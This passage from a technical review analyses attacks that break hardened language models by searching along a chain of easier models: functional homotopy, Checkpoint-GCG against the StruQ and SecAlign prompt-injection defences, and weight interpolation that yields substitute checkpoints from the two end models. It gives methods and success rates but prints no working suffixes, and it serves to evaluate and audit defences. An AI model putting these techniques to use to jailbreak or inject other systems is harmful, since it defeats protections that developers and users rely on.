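All the attacks on a given model had to succeed on the same hardened weights. Working suffixes therefore still existed after Llama-2's safety training for at least 199 of the 200 requests, although random search found one for only 75. Most of Llama-2's apparent protection against random search came from the difficulty of finding these suffixes.

### What the chain adds to other searches

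Wang and colleagues also combined the chain with GCG and AutoDAN. With the chain, GCG's success rate after 1,000 iterations rose from 69.5% to 99.0% on Llama-2 and from 59.0% to 77.5% on Llama-3. Random search with the chain did almost as well, so GCG's clear lead over random search disappeared once both had good starting points. Choosing tokens carefully seems to matter much less when a working suffix is close to the starting point.

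AutoDAN benefited much less. Its success rate rose from 61.5% to 68.5% on Llama-2 and fell from 19.5% to 14.5% on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues attribute its general weakness on Llama-3 to a lack of variety, since all its prompts descend from one family of handwritten texts. If that is right, the chain could not have helped much, because the search can produce only a narrow range of prompts wherever it starts. The easier models may also have led AutoDAN to prompts that were useless on the hardened one. But the fall is only ten requests out of 200, so it could be chance.

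Wang and colleagues also tested whether suffixes found on the weakened models reduced the loss on the original model. They took requests on which GCG had failed and functional homotopy had succeeded, and computed the loss of each intermediate suffix on the original weights. On average, this loss fell fairly steadily and ended below GCG's. The lower final loss is unsurprising, since they chose requests on which only functional homotopy had succeeded. The steady fall is more interesting because it suggests that solving the easier problems brought the search closer to a solution of the hard one, which need not happen in a continuation method.

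Wang and colleagues also tried starting from models that had been weakened less. They chose 25 hard requests on which GCG had failed and the full chain had succeeded. Starting from model 100 produced 13 successes on Llama-2, and starting from model 150 produced 6 on Llama-3. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. The results show that a short chain can be better than none, but many of the full chain's successes depended on starting from a weaker model. This fits the analysis by Dunlavy and O'Leary, in which an intermediate problem helps only if it enlarges the region from which a search can reach a good solution.

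### How much of the gain comes from continuation

Wang and colleagues limited functional homotopy to 1,000 iterations, but they did not count iterations spent on stages of the binary search that failed and whose suffixes the attacker discarded. The direct attacks had to succeed within 1,000 iterations in total, so the comparison somewhat favored functional homotopy.

On Llama-2, doubling the iterations from 500 to 1,000 raised random search's success rate by 9.5 percentage points. By a rough calculation, if every further doubling added as much, random search would need about 90 times as many iterations to reach 99.5%, so uncounted work is unlikely to explain the gap. On Llama-3, doubling added 13.5 points, and random search would need four to five times as many iterations to reach 76.5%. GCG would need only about 2.3 times as many. Direct attacks of this length are feasible, since Wang and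 colleagues mention an earlier attack that allowed up to 10,000 random iterations. The Llama-3 result is therefore much weaker evidence for continuation than the Llama-2 result.

Weakening the model added little time, under ten seconds per request when averaged over all 200, whereas 1,000 iterations of an attack took about an hour. Comparing the attacks by iteration count even favours GCG slightly, because each of its iterations takes longer.

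The success rates remain valid even though the test requests were used in the weakening. Training on test data usually invalidates a result, but here the final test uses the original weights, which this training never changed, and only the suffix passes from the weakened models to the hardened one. However, the experiment does not show how well a chain would work for new requests. The trial with separate training material gives some reason for doubt, since the models near the original were then harder to attack. Someone attacking a single request could weaken the model for that request, as the basic method prescribes, but would then have to repeat the full computation for every new request.

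The paper also contains inconsistencies. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 after 1,000 iterations is 63.5% in the main comparison and 69.5% in the one with the added chain, a difference of 12 requests. The number of saved models is 500 in the description of the binary search and 768 in the description of the training. Neither inconsistency affects the main finding on Llama-2, where functional homotopy leads by about 30 points even against the higher GCG figure. But the unexplained six-point difference is about as large as the changes in AutoDAN's results, which is another reason to give those changes little weight.

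A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues' own results conflict with their illustration of the method. They depict the chain of models with sets of successful suffixes that shrink as the model becomes safer, but in their tests on the Llama models, suffixes that worked on the original often failed on its weakened versions.

### Later tests

Llama-2 and Llama-3 are now old models, and later studies have tested parts of functional homotopy, such as the choice of starting point, more than the complete method. On Gemma 3, Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised triggers for individual requests and then tested each one on 100 other requests. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak instead of the usual string more than doubled the median score, but results varied more between runs. The starting point therefore still matters on a model from 2025, though this search did not change the model's weights.

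Yang and colleagues used their replication of SecAlign to test whether a good starting point would be enough without the intermediate models. GCG had succeeded on this model for 6% of prompts, and their chain of checkpoints, which adapts a suffix for the same prompt from model to model, had succeeded for 88%. Starting GCG from random strings or repetitions of the target word brought no improvement. Starting it from a suffix that had already defeated the same model on another prompt raised its success rate only to 16%.

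Yang and colleagues' jailbreak test was their closest to functional homotopy. They gave Llama-3 8B additional safety training and attacked it with suffixes of only five tokens. They followed 89 models saved during that training, so they did not need to weaken the model. The share of responses without a stock refusal phrase rose from 56% with GCG to 68% with the chain. The average score for how fully a response answers the harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. These gains are smaller than in the prompt-injection test, and some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since GCG had only 500 steps in total.

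## Following the checkpoints of a defence's own training

Developers often save copies of a model's weights during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues use these checkpoints as the chain of models for a continuation attack called Checkpoint-GCG. The attack starts with the model as it was before the defence and moves forward through the developer's own updates, whereas functional homotopy has to create its easier models by undoing safety training.

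### An audit with the developer's files

Outsiders rarely have a defence's checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues present the method as an audit for developers to run before release. Developers usually test a defence with the strongest attack available, but a low ASR can give false confidence because a better attack may appear after people have started to rely on the model. A developer with the checkpoints may be able to find the same weaknesses with an existing attack by running it on easier versions of the model first.

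As in functional homotopy, the attack carries only the suffix over to the finished model, so a suffix that works on that model would work equally well for someone who had never seen a checkpoint.

In the main experiments, the auditor also has the advantage of knowing the user's whole prompt, which someone who plants hostile text on a web page generally wouldn't know.

### From one checkpoint to the next

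Let θ₀ be the undefended model and θ_C the model after C training steps. The auditor picks some of the saved models, always including the first and the last, and runs GCG on each in order. If the chosen training steps are c₁ = 0, c₂, …, c_k = C, then

sᵢ = the suffix that GCG finds on θ_cᵢ when it starts from sᵢ₋₁

The first search starts from the usual 20-token row of punctuation marks, and the last search produces the suffix for the final test.

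GCG moves on from a checkpoint as soon as its suffix succeeds. It also moves on after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the best loss has changed by no more than 0.00001 over 250 consecutive steps. Yang and colleagues added this early stopping because GCG often used up its steps without making progress. After a failure, the next search starts from the suffix with the lowest loss so far.

So a failure at one checkpoint does not end the attack, and the auditor never returns to an easier model, unlike the binary search in functional homotopy. This is closer to Dunlavy and O'Leary's procedure, which accepts the result of each local search even when the search has left the old path.

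Stopping at the first success saves time, but the resulting suffix may only barely work. Yang and colleagues plot one attack from beginning to end. The probability of the target response often fell when the attack moved to a new checkpoint, and a few more steps of GCG restored it. They also ran GCG on each of the same checkpoints for the same number of steps, but started from the punctuation marks every time. These searches made progress on the early checkpoints, but on later ones the probability stayed near zero. In this example, at least, the attack depended on carrying the suffix forward from one checkpoint to the next.

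### The two defences

Yang and colleagues audited StruQ and SecAlign. *StruQ* (2024) combined supervised training with a program that puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data in separate, marked parts of the input. SecAlign keeps this separation. Chen and colleagues build each SecAlign training example by taking the instruction from one ordinary example and inserting it into the data of another. The desired response answers the original instruction, and the undesired response answers the inserted one.

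In training, SecAlign nearly always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models trained this way had partly learned a shortcut, which was to ignore whatever instruction came last. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sometimes ignored the user's real request and produced nothing. Moving about half of the training injections to the start of the data raised the share of tool-use tasks that this model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. A low attack success rate on injections at the end of the data may therefore partly reflect this shortcut.

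In the first tests of SecAlign, Chen and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded against it in 0% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Others repeated the finding, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on fine-tuned defences, described SecAlign as robust against almost all the injections that GCG generates.

Part of this success came from a flaw in the test. Yang and colleagues found that the original code calculated GCG's loss with one prompt template but tested the resulting suffix with another. When they repeated the test, GCG succeeded in 6% of cases on Llama-3 and 18% on Mistral. The effect on StruQ was larger, with GCG's success rate on Mistral rising from 15% to 88%. *Meta-SecAlign*, a later paper by the defence's own developers, reports GCG success rates against SecAlign of 28.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 53.8% on Llama-3.3-70B. These are different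 models, but the figures also suggest that the first results were too optimistic.

### Results on individual prompts

The main experiment used 50 prompts for each combination of model and defence, with the usual test of whether the model printed one fixed word. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on the final model twice, once with 500 steps and once with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used on the same prompt.

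| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of prompts. The ordinary GCG figure for StruQ on Llama-3 is uncertain because Yang and colleagues give 26% in their main results and 42% in their comparison with the original tests, and they do not explain the difference.

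The gap on SecAlign between 88% and 12% is far too large to be due to chance. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 94% and about 6% to 24%, respectively.

The equal-steps comparison has a weakness, because the early stopping rule also applied to ordinary GCG. A search that got stuck for 250 steps ended, even if it had most of its steps left. Some failed searches ran for thousands of steps, so early stopping can't explain the whole gap. A stricter control would have restarted each stuck search from a new string until it had used every step. Yang and colleagues did try random restarts, but with only 500 steps in total, and the ASR stayed at 6%.

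SecAlign protected Llama-3 best and Qwen2 worst against ordinary GCG. It protected Llama-3 slightly less well than Qwen2 against Checkpoint-GCG, although the difference was only two prompts. GCG's low success rate on Llama-3 was therefore a poor measure of how many prompts had a working suffix.

The method also worked with other targets and another search. On 20 prompts, each with a different injected instruction and target phrase, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and GCG with the same number of steps on 15%, again against SecAlign on Llama-3. Yang and colleagues then replaced GCG with BEAST, a gradient-free search. BEAST failed on all 20 prompts when applied directly to the final model, but succeeded on 16 when it used the checkpoints. The benefit of the chain therefore doesn't depend on GCG's token gradients, which fits the results of functional homotopy with random search.

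### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix that works on only one prompt is of limited use to someone who cannot see the prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked for universal suffixes, which are meant to work on many prompts. At every checkpoint they began with one of ten training prompts and added the others one at a time, adjusting the suffix until it worked on all ten. If no suffix did, they kept the one with the lowest average loss and moved to the next checkpoint.

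Against SecAlign on Llama-3, the final suffix succeeded on 75.3% of 198 prompts not used in the search. The suffix from ordinary GCG succeeded on none, even with the same number of steps. The corresponding success rates were 89.9% and 3.0% for Mistral, and 78.3% and 3.5% for Qwen2.

Against StruQ, ordinary GCG with the same number of steps as Checkpoint-GCG found a suffix that worked on 74.2% of the new prompts for Llama-3 and 91.4% for Mistral, compared with 88.9% and 99.0% for Checkpoint-GCG. The checkpoints still helped, but extra steps alone did nearly as well. Against SecAlign, ordinary GCG with equal steps achieved almost nothing, so more steps from the same starting point did not overcome whatever DPO training did to obstruct the search.

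Yang and colleagues tested whether the suffixes would work on a different kind of prompt, using 500 from another collection. Against SecAlign, the attack success rate fell to 40.0% on Llama-3 but stayed at 88.6% on Mistral and 78.8% on Qwen2.

Longer suffixes did worse on new prompts. On Llama-3, suffixes of 20, 25 and 30 tokens all worked on the ten training prompts, but their success rates on the 198 others were 75.3%, 64.1% and 45.5%. A longer suffix gives the search more freedom to fit the training prompts specifically.

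Yang and colleagues also calculate the chance that a universal suffix succeeds at least once in k attempts on different prompts:

1 − (1 − ASR)^k

At an ASR of 75.3%, five attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. That assumption is reasonable for prompts drawn at random from a large pool. It is less reasonable for an attacker who targets one company's assistant, because the prompts may all resemble each other and a suffix that fails once may keep failing.

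A single string defeats the defence on about 149 of 198 new prompts, so most of these prompts share a weakness that SecAlign's training had not removed. The individual attacks could not show this, because each prompt had its own suffix and the 44 weaknesses could have been unrelated.

### How many checkpoints the attack needs

If the attack works by following a gradually changing solution, it should fail more often when the models in the chain are further apart. Yang and colleagues tested this on SecAlign's training of Llama-3, which produced 898 checkpoints. They ran the attack on 20 prompts with different selections of these checkpoints. One selection used those where the gradient of the training loss was largest, and another used evenly spaced ones.

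| Selection | Checkpoints | ASR | Average GCG steps per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 898 | 100% | 4,228 |
| Largest gradients | 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| Largest gradients | 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| Largest gradients | 41 | 90% | 1,764 |
| Largest gradients | 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| Largest gradients | 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| Largest gradients | 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| Largest gradients | 5 | 20% | 798 |
| Even intervals | 91 | 95% | 4,037 |
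| Even intervals | 19 | 65% | 4,676 |
| Even intervals | 10 | 65% | 2,659 |

This is the closest the experiments come to a direct test of path-following, and the gradient-based selections fit the theory well. The attack could skip more than nine tenths of the checkpoints without lowering its success rate, but the rate fell sharply when fewer than about 30 were used. The attack also needed more GCG steps at each checkpoint as the gaps widened, averaging 32 with 64 checkpoints, 101 with 12, and 160 with five.

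The total number of steps cannot explain these results. Using the 19 evenly spaced checkpoints, the attack took 4,676 steps per prompt, more than with any other selection, and succeeded on 65% of prompts. Using the 64 checkpoints with large gradients, it took fewer than half as many steps and succeeded on every prompt.

Yang and colleagues conclude that selecting checkpoints by gradient gives the best balance of success and computation. This holds for large selections, but evenly spaced checkpoints did better in small ones. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints succeeded on 65% of the 20 prompts, while 12 selected by gradient succeeded on 45%, a difference of four prompts that could be due to chance. The 100% success rate for 102 checkpoints should also be treated with caution, since the same selection succeeded on 88% of the 50 prompts in the main experiment.

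Small selections based on gradients might do badly, plausibly because the gradients were largest between about training steps 10 and 50, so a short list of the largest would fall mostly within that period. The attack then has to cross most of the remaining 850 or so updates in a few jumps, and many small updates can add up to a large change. By the margin bound, what matters is the distance between successive models in the chain, which the gradient at a single step does not measure. An auditor could instead track the loss of the current suffix and choose the next checkpoint just before the suffix stops working, much as a numerical continuation program adjusts its step size.

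Most of the difficulty for the attack also fell between steps 10 and 50, about 5% of the training. At earlier checkpoints, the suffix from the previous model often worked immediately, and after step 50 it needed few changes. The largest change came early, while the model was still close to its undefended state, whereas in the simple example of functional homotopy it came at the end of the return, next to the hardened model.

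The attack does not have to follow this period closely. The ten evenly spaced checkpoints were 100 training steps apart, so that chain skipped the whole difficult period by going straight from the undefended model to step 100, and the attack still succeeded on 13 of 20 prompts. A coarse chain can evidently work with enough search at each stage. This result fits the idea of tracing a continuous path less well than it fits Dunlavy and O'Leary's account, in which an intermediate problem helps by giving the search a larger region from which to reach a good solution.

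### Why refusal training gave a smaller gain

Checkpoint-GCG gained much less over ordinary GCG in the jailbreak test, where the additional safety training mixed ordinary instructions with 2,000 harmful requests and refusals. It raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, cutting failures by about a quarter. Against SecAlign on the same model, it cut them by nearly nine tenths.

Yang and colleagues did not repeat this test with equal steps, so extra computation could account for the whole gain. On StruQ, extra steps alone had raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 26% to 50%, twice the improvement in the jailbreak test.

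The starting model probably matters too. A continuation method needs an easy problem at the start, and the prompt-injection attack had one. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual alignment training gives no protection against injections, and GCG defeated the undefended Llama-3 on every prompt. For jailbreaks, the same model is already hard to attack because Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests. The chain of checkpoints covers only the additional training, so the attack has no easier models to help it overcome Meta's training. Functional homotopy starts from an easy problem and nearly always succeeded in jailbreaking Llama-2, so jailbreaks themselves do not seem to be the obstacle.

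Yang and colleagues also shortened the suffix from 20 tokens to five, because avoiding a refusal phrase is easier than producing an exact word. With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this reduces the number of possible suffixes from about 10¹⁰² to about 10²⁵, and some requests may have no working suffix that short. A lower loss on the agreeing opening phrase also need not improve the score on StrongREJECT, which measures how fully a response answers the request. Repeating the test with 20 tokens and a chain that starts from a model without any refusal training would show how much these choices mattered.

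### Training on the suffixes that the audit finds

Yang and colleagues tested whether further training could repair the weaknesses found in the SecAlign audit of Llama-3. They added the successful suffixes to 30 of the audit's prompts and trained the model further with DPO to prefer the correct responses. They then attacked the new model on the other 20 prompts with Checkpoint-GCG, using all 35 checkpoints of the additional training. This was a demanding test because the first search started from a suffix that had already defeated the old model.

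The ASR fell from 100% to 50%. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training with two other sets of examples. The ASR was 95% when the examples contained the injected instruction without any suffix, and 85% when they contained suffixes from ordinary GCG.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to resist strong attacks, not just to recognise what a GCG suffix looks like. This is reasonable, but the benefit may simply come from training on successful attacks, however the developer finds them. Ordinary GCG had failed on most of these prompts, so most of its suffixes did not fool the model, and DPO learns little from examples that the model already handles correctly. The samples are also small, and a difference between 10 and 17 successes in 20 would arise by chance about one time in 25.

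All the training and testing used the same injected instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other instructions. After training on 30 successful attacks, the model still failed on half of the new prompts.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on a much larger scale in *SecPO*. During training, their system generates up to 240 injections for an example and trains the model on the strongest. Another language model writes and revises the injections as readable text, which is much faster than running GCG inside the training loop.

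They also changed the loss from DPO to SecPO. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the undefended model, which tends to follow the injection in an injected prompt. The loss flattens out once the undesired response is much less likely than under the copy, even if it is still too likely. SecPO sets a stricter standard by taking the copy's probabilities from the same prompt without the injection. Each example still pushes the weights in the same direction, but examples where the injection misled the undefended model now count for more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the log probability of the undesired responses fell to about −700 with SecPO and about −400 with DPO.

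With both changes, an attacker given 800 attempts per task had an ASR of 8.8% on a set of tool-use tasks against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign. This supports the view that earlier defences failed partly because they had trained on weak attacks. The result is less informative about continuation, because the main tests assume an attacker who can't see the weights and who writes readable injections. SecAlign had also looked secure until someone searched along its checkpoints.

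### The case for auditing before release

Yang and colleagues argue that a reported ASR near zero amounts to a promise to users, and that developers should try to break it before anyone else does. The field's history supports them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that later evaluations exposed flaws in most new heuristic defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. For example, SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, had single-digit ASRs against fixed attacks, but according to Chen, Peng and colleagues, adaptive attacks now succeed against it more than 95% of the time. Some of these attacks need no access to the weights.

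In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a general argument for giving testers more power than real attackers have, which they compare to designing a building for several times its expected load. Searching for bad inputs can only give a lower limit on how badly a model might behave, because the search may miss the worst ones, so they also attacked models by changing their weights or internal activations. On models trained to forget hazardous biology, fine-tuning attacks generally did better than the best attacks that changed only the input, and the success of the two was correlated. An evaluator could use such attacks to estimate cautiously the risk from inputs that nobody has found yet.

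When Checkpoint-GCG succeeds, it produces an input that works on the unmodified model, which proves that the model has a weakness. A successful fine-tuning attack shows only how a modified model behaves, and the original may have no input that produces the same behaviour. If an audit with Checkpoint-GCG finds no such input, one may still exist. A developer who has trained the model on suffixes found by Checkpoint-GCG needs a different attack to check the result.

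The strongest objection to relying on such audits is that they measure whether weaknesses exist, while users also care how hard they are to find. On Llama-3, ordinary GCG did far worse against SecAlign than against StruQ, while Checkpoint-GCG did almost as well against SecAlign as against StruQ. If real attackers can only search directly, SecAlign is a substantial improvement that the audit makes look minor. But that advantage lasts only until someone publishes a universal suffix, which others can then copy without searching. Developers would do best to report the success rates of both attacks.

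The suffixes may also be easy to stop. Chen, Peng and colleagues exclude from their main tests attackers who have access to the weights, partly because a filter for improbable text can catch gibberish. Yang and colleagues also recommend such filters, along with limits on what an AI agent can do if an injection succeeds. An audit of the model alone therefore overstates the danger to a system with these protections, though it is still a fair test of a claim about the model.

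An audit takes a moderate amount of computation. Yang and colleagues call it comparable to a standard evaluation, which is somewhat generous. At three seconds per GCG step, working through the 102 selected checkpoints took about two and a half hours per prompt on one high-end processor, against 25 minutes for 500 steps of ordinary GCG. A selection of 64 would have taken about an hour and 40 minutes. Storage is a minor problem for SecAlign, because each checkpoint records only the low-rank corrections, fewer than 0.5% of the weights. All 898 checkpoints would take up less than five times the space of the model.

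Keeping the checkpoints secret does not remove the weakness and may not prevent this kind of attack. Yang and colleagues also used substitute checkpoints, which they made by mixing the weights of the undefended and defended models.

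## Moving in a straight line between two sets of weights

Yang and colleagues made their substitute checkpoints by weight interpolation, which mixes two models weight by weight. If θ₀ is the undefended model and θ₁ the hardened one, the mixture is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

For example, a weight that equals 0.50 in the undefended model and 0.58 in the hardened one becomes 0.52 at α = 0.25. The same α applies to every weight in the network, so a single number picks out a complete model. Another way to write the mixture is

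θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The difference in brackets is everything the safety fine-tuning changed, and α sets how much of that change is applied. Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two sets of weights, and values above 1 extrapolate past the hardened model, exaggerating the change.

### Scaling the correction in a LoRA-tuned model

For a model hardened with LoRA, the formula becomes simpler. A layer has the matrix W₀ before the fine-tuning and W₀ + BA after it, so the mixture is

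(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + αBA

Moving along the line therefore scales the correction up or down. The factor α has to multiply the product BA, because halving both B and A would leave only a quarter of the correction.

LoRA software usually has such a factor built in. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues write the layer as W + (γ/r)BA, where r is the rank and γ is a constant set to 8 for training. Changing γ to 4 after training gives the model halfway along the line.

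In the original SecAlign, Chen and colleagues trained corrections only for the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. All other weights are therefore the same at every point on the line.

A straight line is the shortest path between two models. The distance between θ(α) and θ(α′) is |α − α′| · ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, so an attacker can make the steps as small as necessary. Neighbouring checkpoints, by contrast, are at least one training update apart. If the attack loss changes equally fast on both paths, the margin bound requires fewer steps along the line than along the winding training path.

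But no one trained the models on the line. The developer's updates lowered the training loss along a different path, and a model on the line between two good models can have a higher loss than either, which is called a loss barrier.

### Fifty-one models between Llama-3 and SecAlign

Yang and colleagues tested whether such mixtures could replace real checkpoints. They interpolated between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its SecAlign version to produce 51 models, then ran Checkpoint-GCG on them in order. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.9% to 97.2%) and took an average of 1,205 GCG steps, or roughly an hour, per prompt.

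The closest comparison is with the attack that used 29 real checkpoints, which also succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts and took 1,475 steps. The attack on the mixtures needed about 24 steps per model and the one on the checkpoints about 51, as one would expect if the mixtures were closer together. The number of steps varies a lot between prompts and only 20 were tested, so the lower total for the mixtures isn't good evidence that the line is more efficient.

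The result still rules out one explanation of why Checkpoint-GCG works. Real checkpoints record the order in which the model learned to resist injections, and the attack might have depended on undoing that learning one step at a time. Models on the line don't preserve this order, since at α = 0.3 the model contains 30% of every change that SecAlign's training made, whether the change came early or late. The attack worked about as well on these models, so a gradual series of models between the two ends was enough without the original order of learning, at least for this one LoRA-tuned pair.

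It is uncertain how far this extends. Yang and colleagues don't say how they spaced the 51 models, and they didn't try fewer, so the experiment doesn't show how gradual the series has to be. SecAlign also changes few weights, whereas full fine-tuning can change all of them, and the models in the middle of a longer line might behave less predictably.

Interpolation requires only the two end models, so an attacker doesn't need the developer's unreleased files if the developer adds a defence to a public model and releases the weights. With ordinary safety training, outsiders often can't interpolate because they lack the starting model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* that the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen released their final models without the supervised versions from which preference training had started. Functional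 homotopy avoids this problem because the attacker makes the models that are easier to attack.

### Why behaviour can jump while probabilities change smoothly

The weights change steadily along the line, and so do the probabilities that the model computes from them. The response can still change suddenly. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. Suppose that only two openings are plausible, one that complies with a request and one that refuses it. If g is the logit of compliance minus the logit of refusal, the probability of compliance is

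P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose also that g = 3 − 8α.

| α | Logit gap g | Probability of compliance | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | complies |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.73 | complies |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | refuses |
| 1 | −5 | 0.007 | refuses |

The probability falls smoothly, but under greedy decoding the model switches from always complying to always refusing as α rises past 0.375. If the model instead sampled its opening, the share of refusals would rise gradually.

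Averaging over many prompts can hide these jumps. A prompt with a gap of 1 − 8α flips at α = 0.125, and one with a gap of 5 − 8α flips at α = 0.625. Over hundreds of prompts, the refusal rate may look like a smooth curve even though each prompt flips abruptly. The curve then mainly shows how the flipping points are spread out.

The example also shows how the intermediate models help an attacker. Suppose that a suffix raises the gap by the same amount at every α. To make the model comply, it has to raise the gap by more than 8α − 3. This means no increase is needed at α = 0, while the threshold is 1 at α = 0.5 and 5 at the hardened model. With 51 evenly spaced models, the threshold rises by only 0.16 from one model to the next. A direct search on the hardened model has to find the whole increase of 5 from a starting string that may offer no useful direction. Real suffixes don't have the same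 effect on every model, so the attack has to keep adjusting them.

Assuming that the gap changes in a straight line is a simplification, because a network's logits are not a linear function of its weights. Some evidence suggests that this simplification is reasonable for fine-tuned language models. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) took two models trained to produce text with opposite properties and compared mixing their weights with running both and mixing their outputs. For α between 0 and 1, the two methods gave almost identical results.

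If mixing weights has the same effect as mixing logits, the gap is (1 − α)g₀ + αg₁, where g₀ and g₁ are the gaps of the two end models. With g₀ = 3 and g₁ = −5, this gives the 3 − 8α in the example. But the comparison was of general properties of generated text, while an attack depends on the probability of a few particular tokens, which could deviate more from a straight line.

### Safety and ability at partial strength

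Researchers have mostly studied such lines to find models that are safe without losing too much of their ability. Chen and colleagues use interpolation as a control that users of Meta-SecAlign can adjust without further training. They scaled the correction in their 70-billion-parameter Llama model to several strengths and tested each version on six collections of prompt injections and eight tests of ability. As the correction became stronger, the average attack success rate fell steadily, while the average ability score stayed between about 74.2% and 75.0%.

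The flat average could have hidden a large loss on the 97 tasks in which the model has to use tools. It weights each test by its number of questions, so those tasks count for far less than a collection of 9,100 instructions. The share of them that the model completed rose from 59.8% without the correction to 84.5% with all of it, and this barely affected the average. The injections were also fixed texts, so the falling ASR doesn't show that the model's success set had shrunk.

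General alignment training often reduces a model's abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared a wide range of methods for reducing the loss caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Averaging the weights from before and after the training gave the best trade-off between alignment and retained ability. The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, and later ones used Mistral-7B.

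The same study found that averaging different layers produced very different trade-offs, and that giving each layer its own ratio could work better than using a single α for all layers. A straight line is therefore only one of many gradual paths between two models. However, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that copying more blocks of weights from a safety-tuned model into an untuned one sometimes made the resulting model refuse less.

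Interpolation can also combine more than two models. *SLIM* (2026) describes a method for choosing the shares in a weighted average of several specialised models, one of them trained for safety. The shares are chosen to maximise the average score on instructions, mathematics, code, other languages and safety. When all five counted equally, the safety model's share was 0.26 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B. When safety counted half as much, the predicted share fell to 0.16 for Gemma and 0 for Llama.

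These are the method's own predictions, and they depend on which other models are in the mixture, since a model trained to follow instructions may already refuse some requests. Still, someone who merges models for the best overall score can easily keep only a small fraction of the safety training. In the logit example, a fraction of 0.26 would leave the greedy response unchanged.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, used interpolation to limit the side effects of a defence. Their attack adds random noise to the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, without changing the prompt. This often turned a refusal into a harmful answer. As a defence, they trained models for 20 steps to keep giving their original responses when noise was added to a vulnerable layer. They then mixed the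 weights of each trained model with those of its original, using the largest share of the trained model, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original's.

The table shows the results before and after. The attack success rate is an average over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

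| Model | Share of trained model | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.2 | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 0.3 | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.2 | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
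| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

Adding a fifth of the weight change from training roughly halved the attack's success on two of the base models. The smallest share, 0.1, brought the smallest improvement. Gu and colleagues don't give results for the trained models before mixing, so we can't tell how much robustness the mixing gave up. The safety judge's labels matched human labels on only 79 of 100 responses, which makes the smaller differences uncertain.

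The last row suggests that ability can fall abruptly along a line. A share of 0.1 did not lower this model's CommonsenseQA score. If the search went up in steps of 0.1, as the chosen values imply, a share of 0.2 must have lowered it by more than five points. The steady scores that Chen and colleagues found for their 70-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold for every pair. A continuation attack may still work despite such a dip, since it only requires each model to respond to the suffix in roughly the same way as its neighbours.

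### Going past the hardened model

If applying part of the change from fine-tuning helps and applying all of it helps more, going beyond it might help further. Zheng and colleagues tested this for general helpfulness. They first interpolated between supervised models and their preference-trained versions, and found that the mixtures usually scored between the two. They then extended the line by a fraction β beyond the preference-trained model, to α = 1 + β.

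Their argument uses a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, and let Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. For a small β,

Ω(θ₁ + βΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + β · ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

If Ω is still rising in the direction of Δθ when training ends, a short extra step in that direction improves the model. This is plausible because preference training is designed to keep a model close to its starting point and may stop before reaching the best model.

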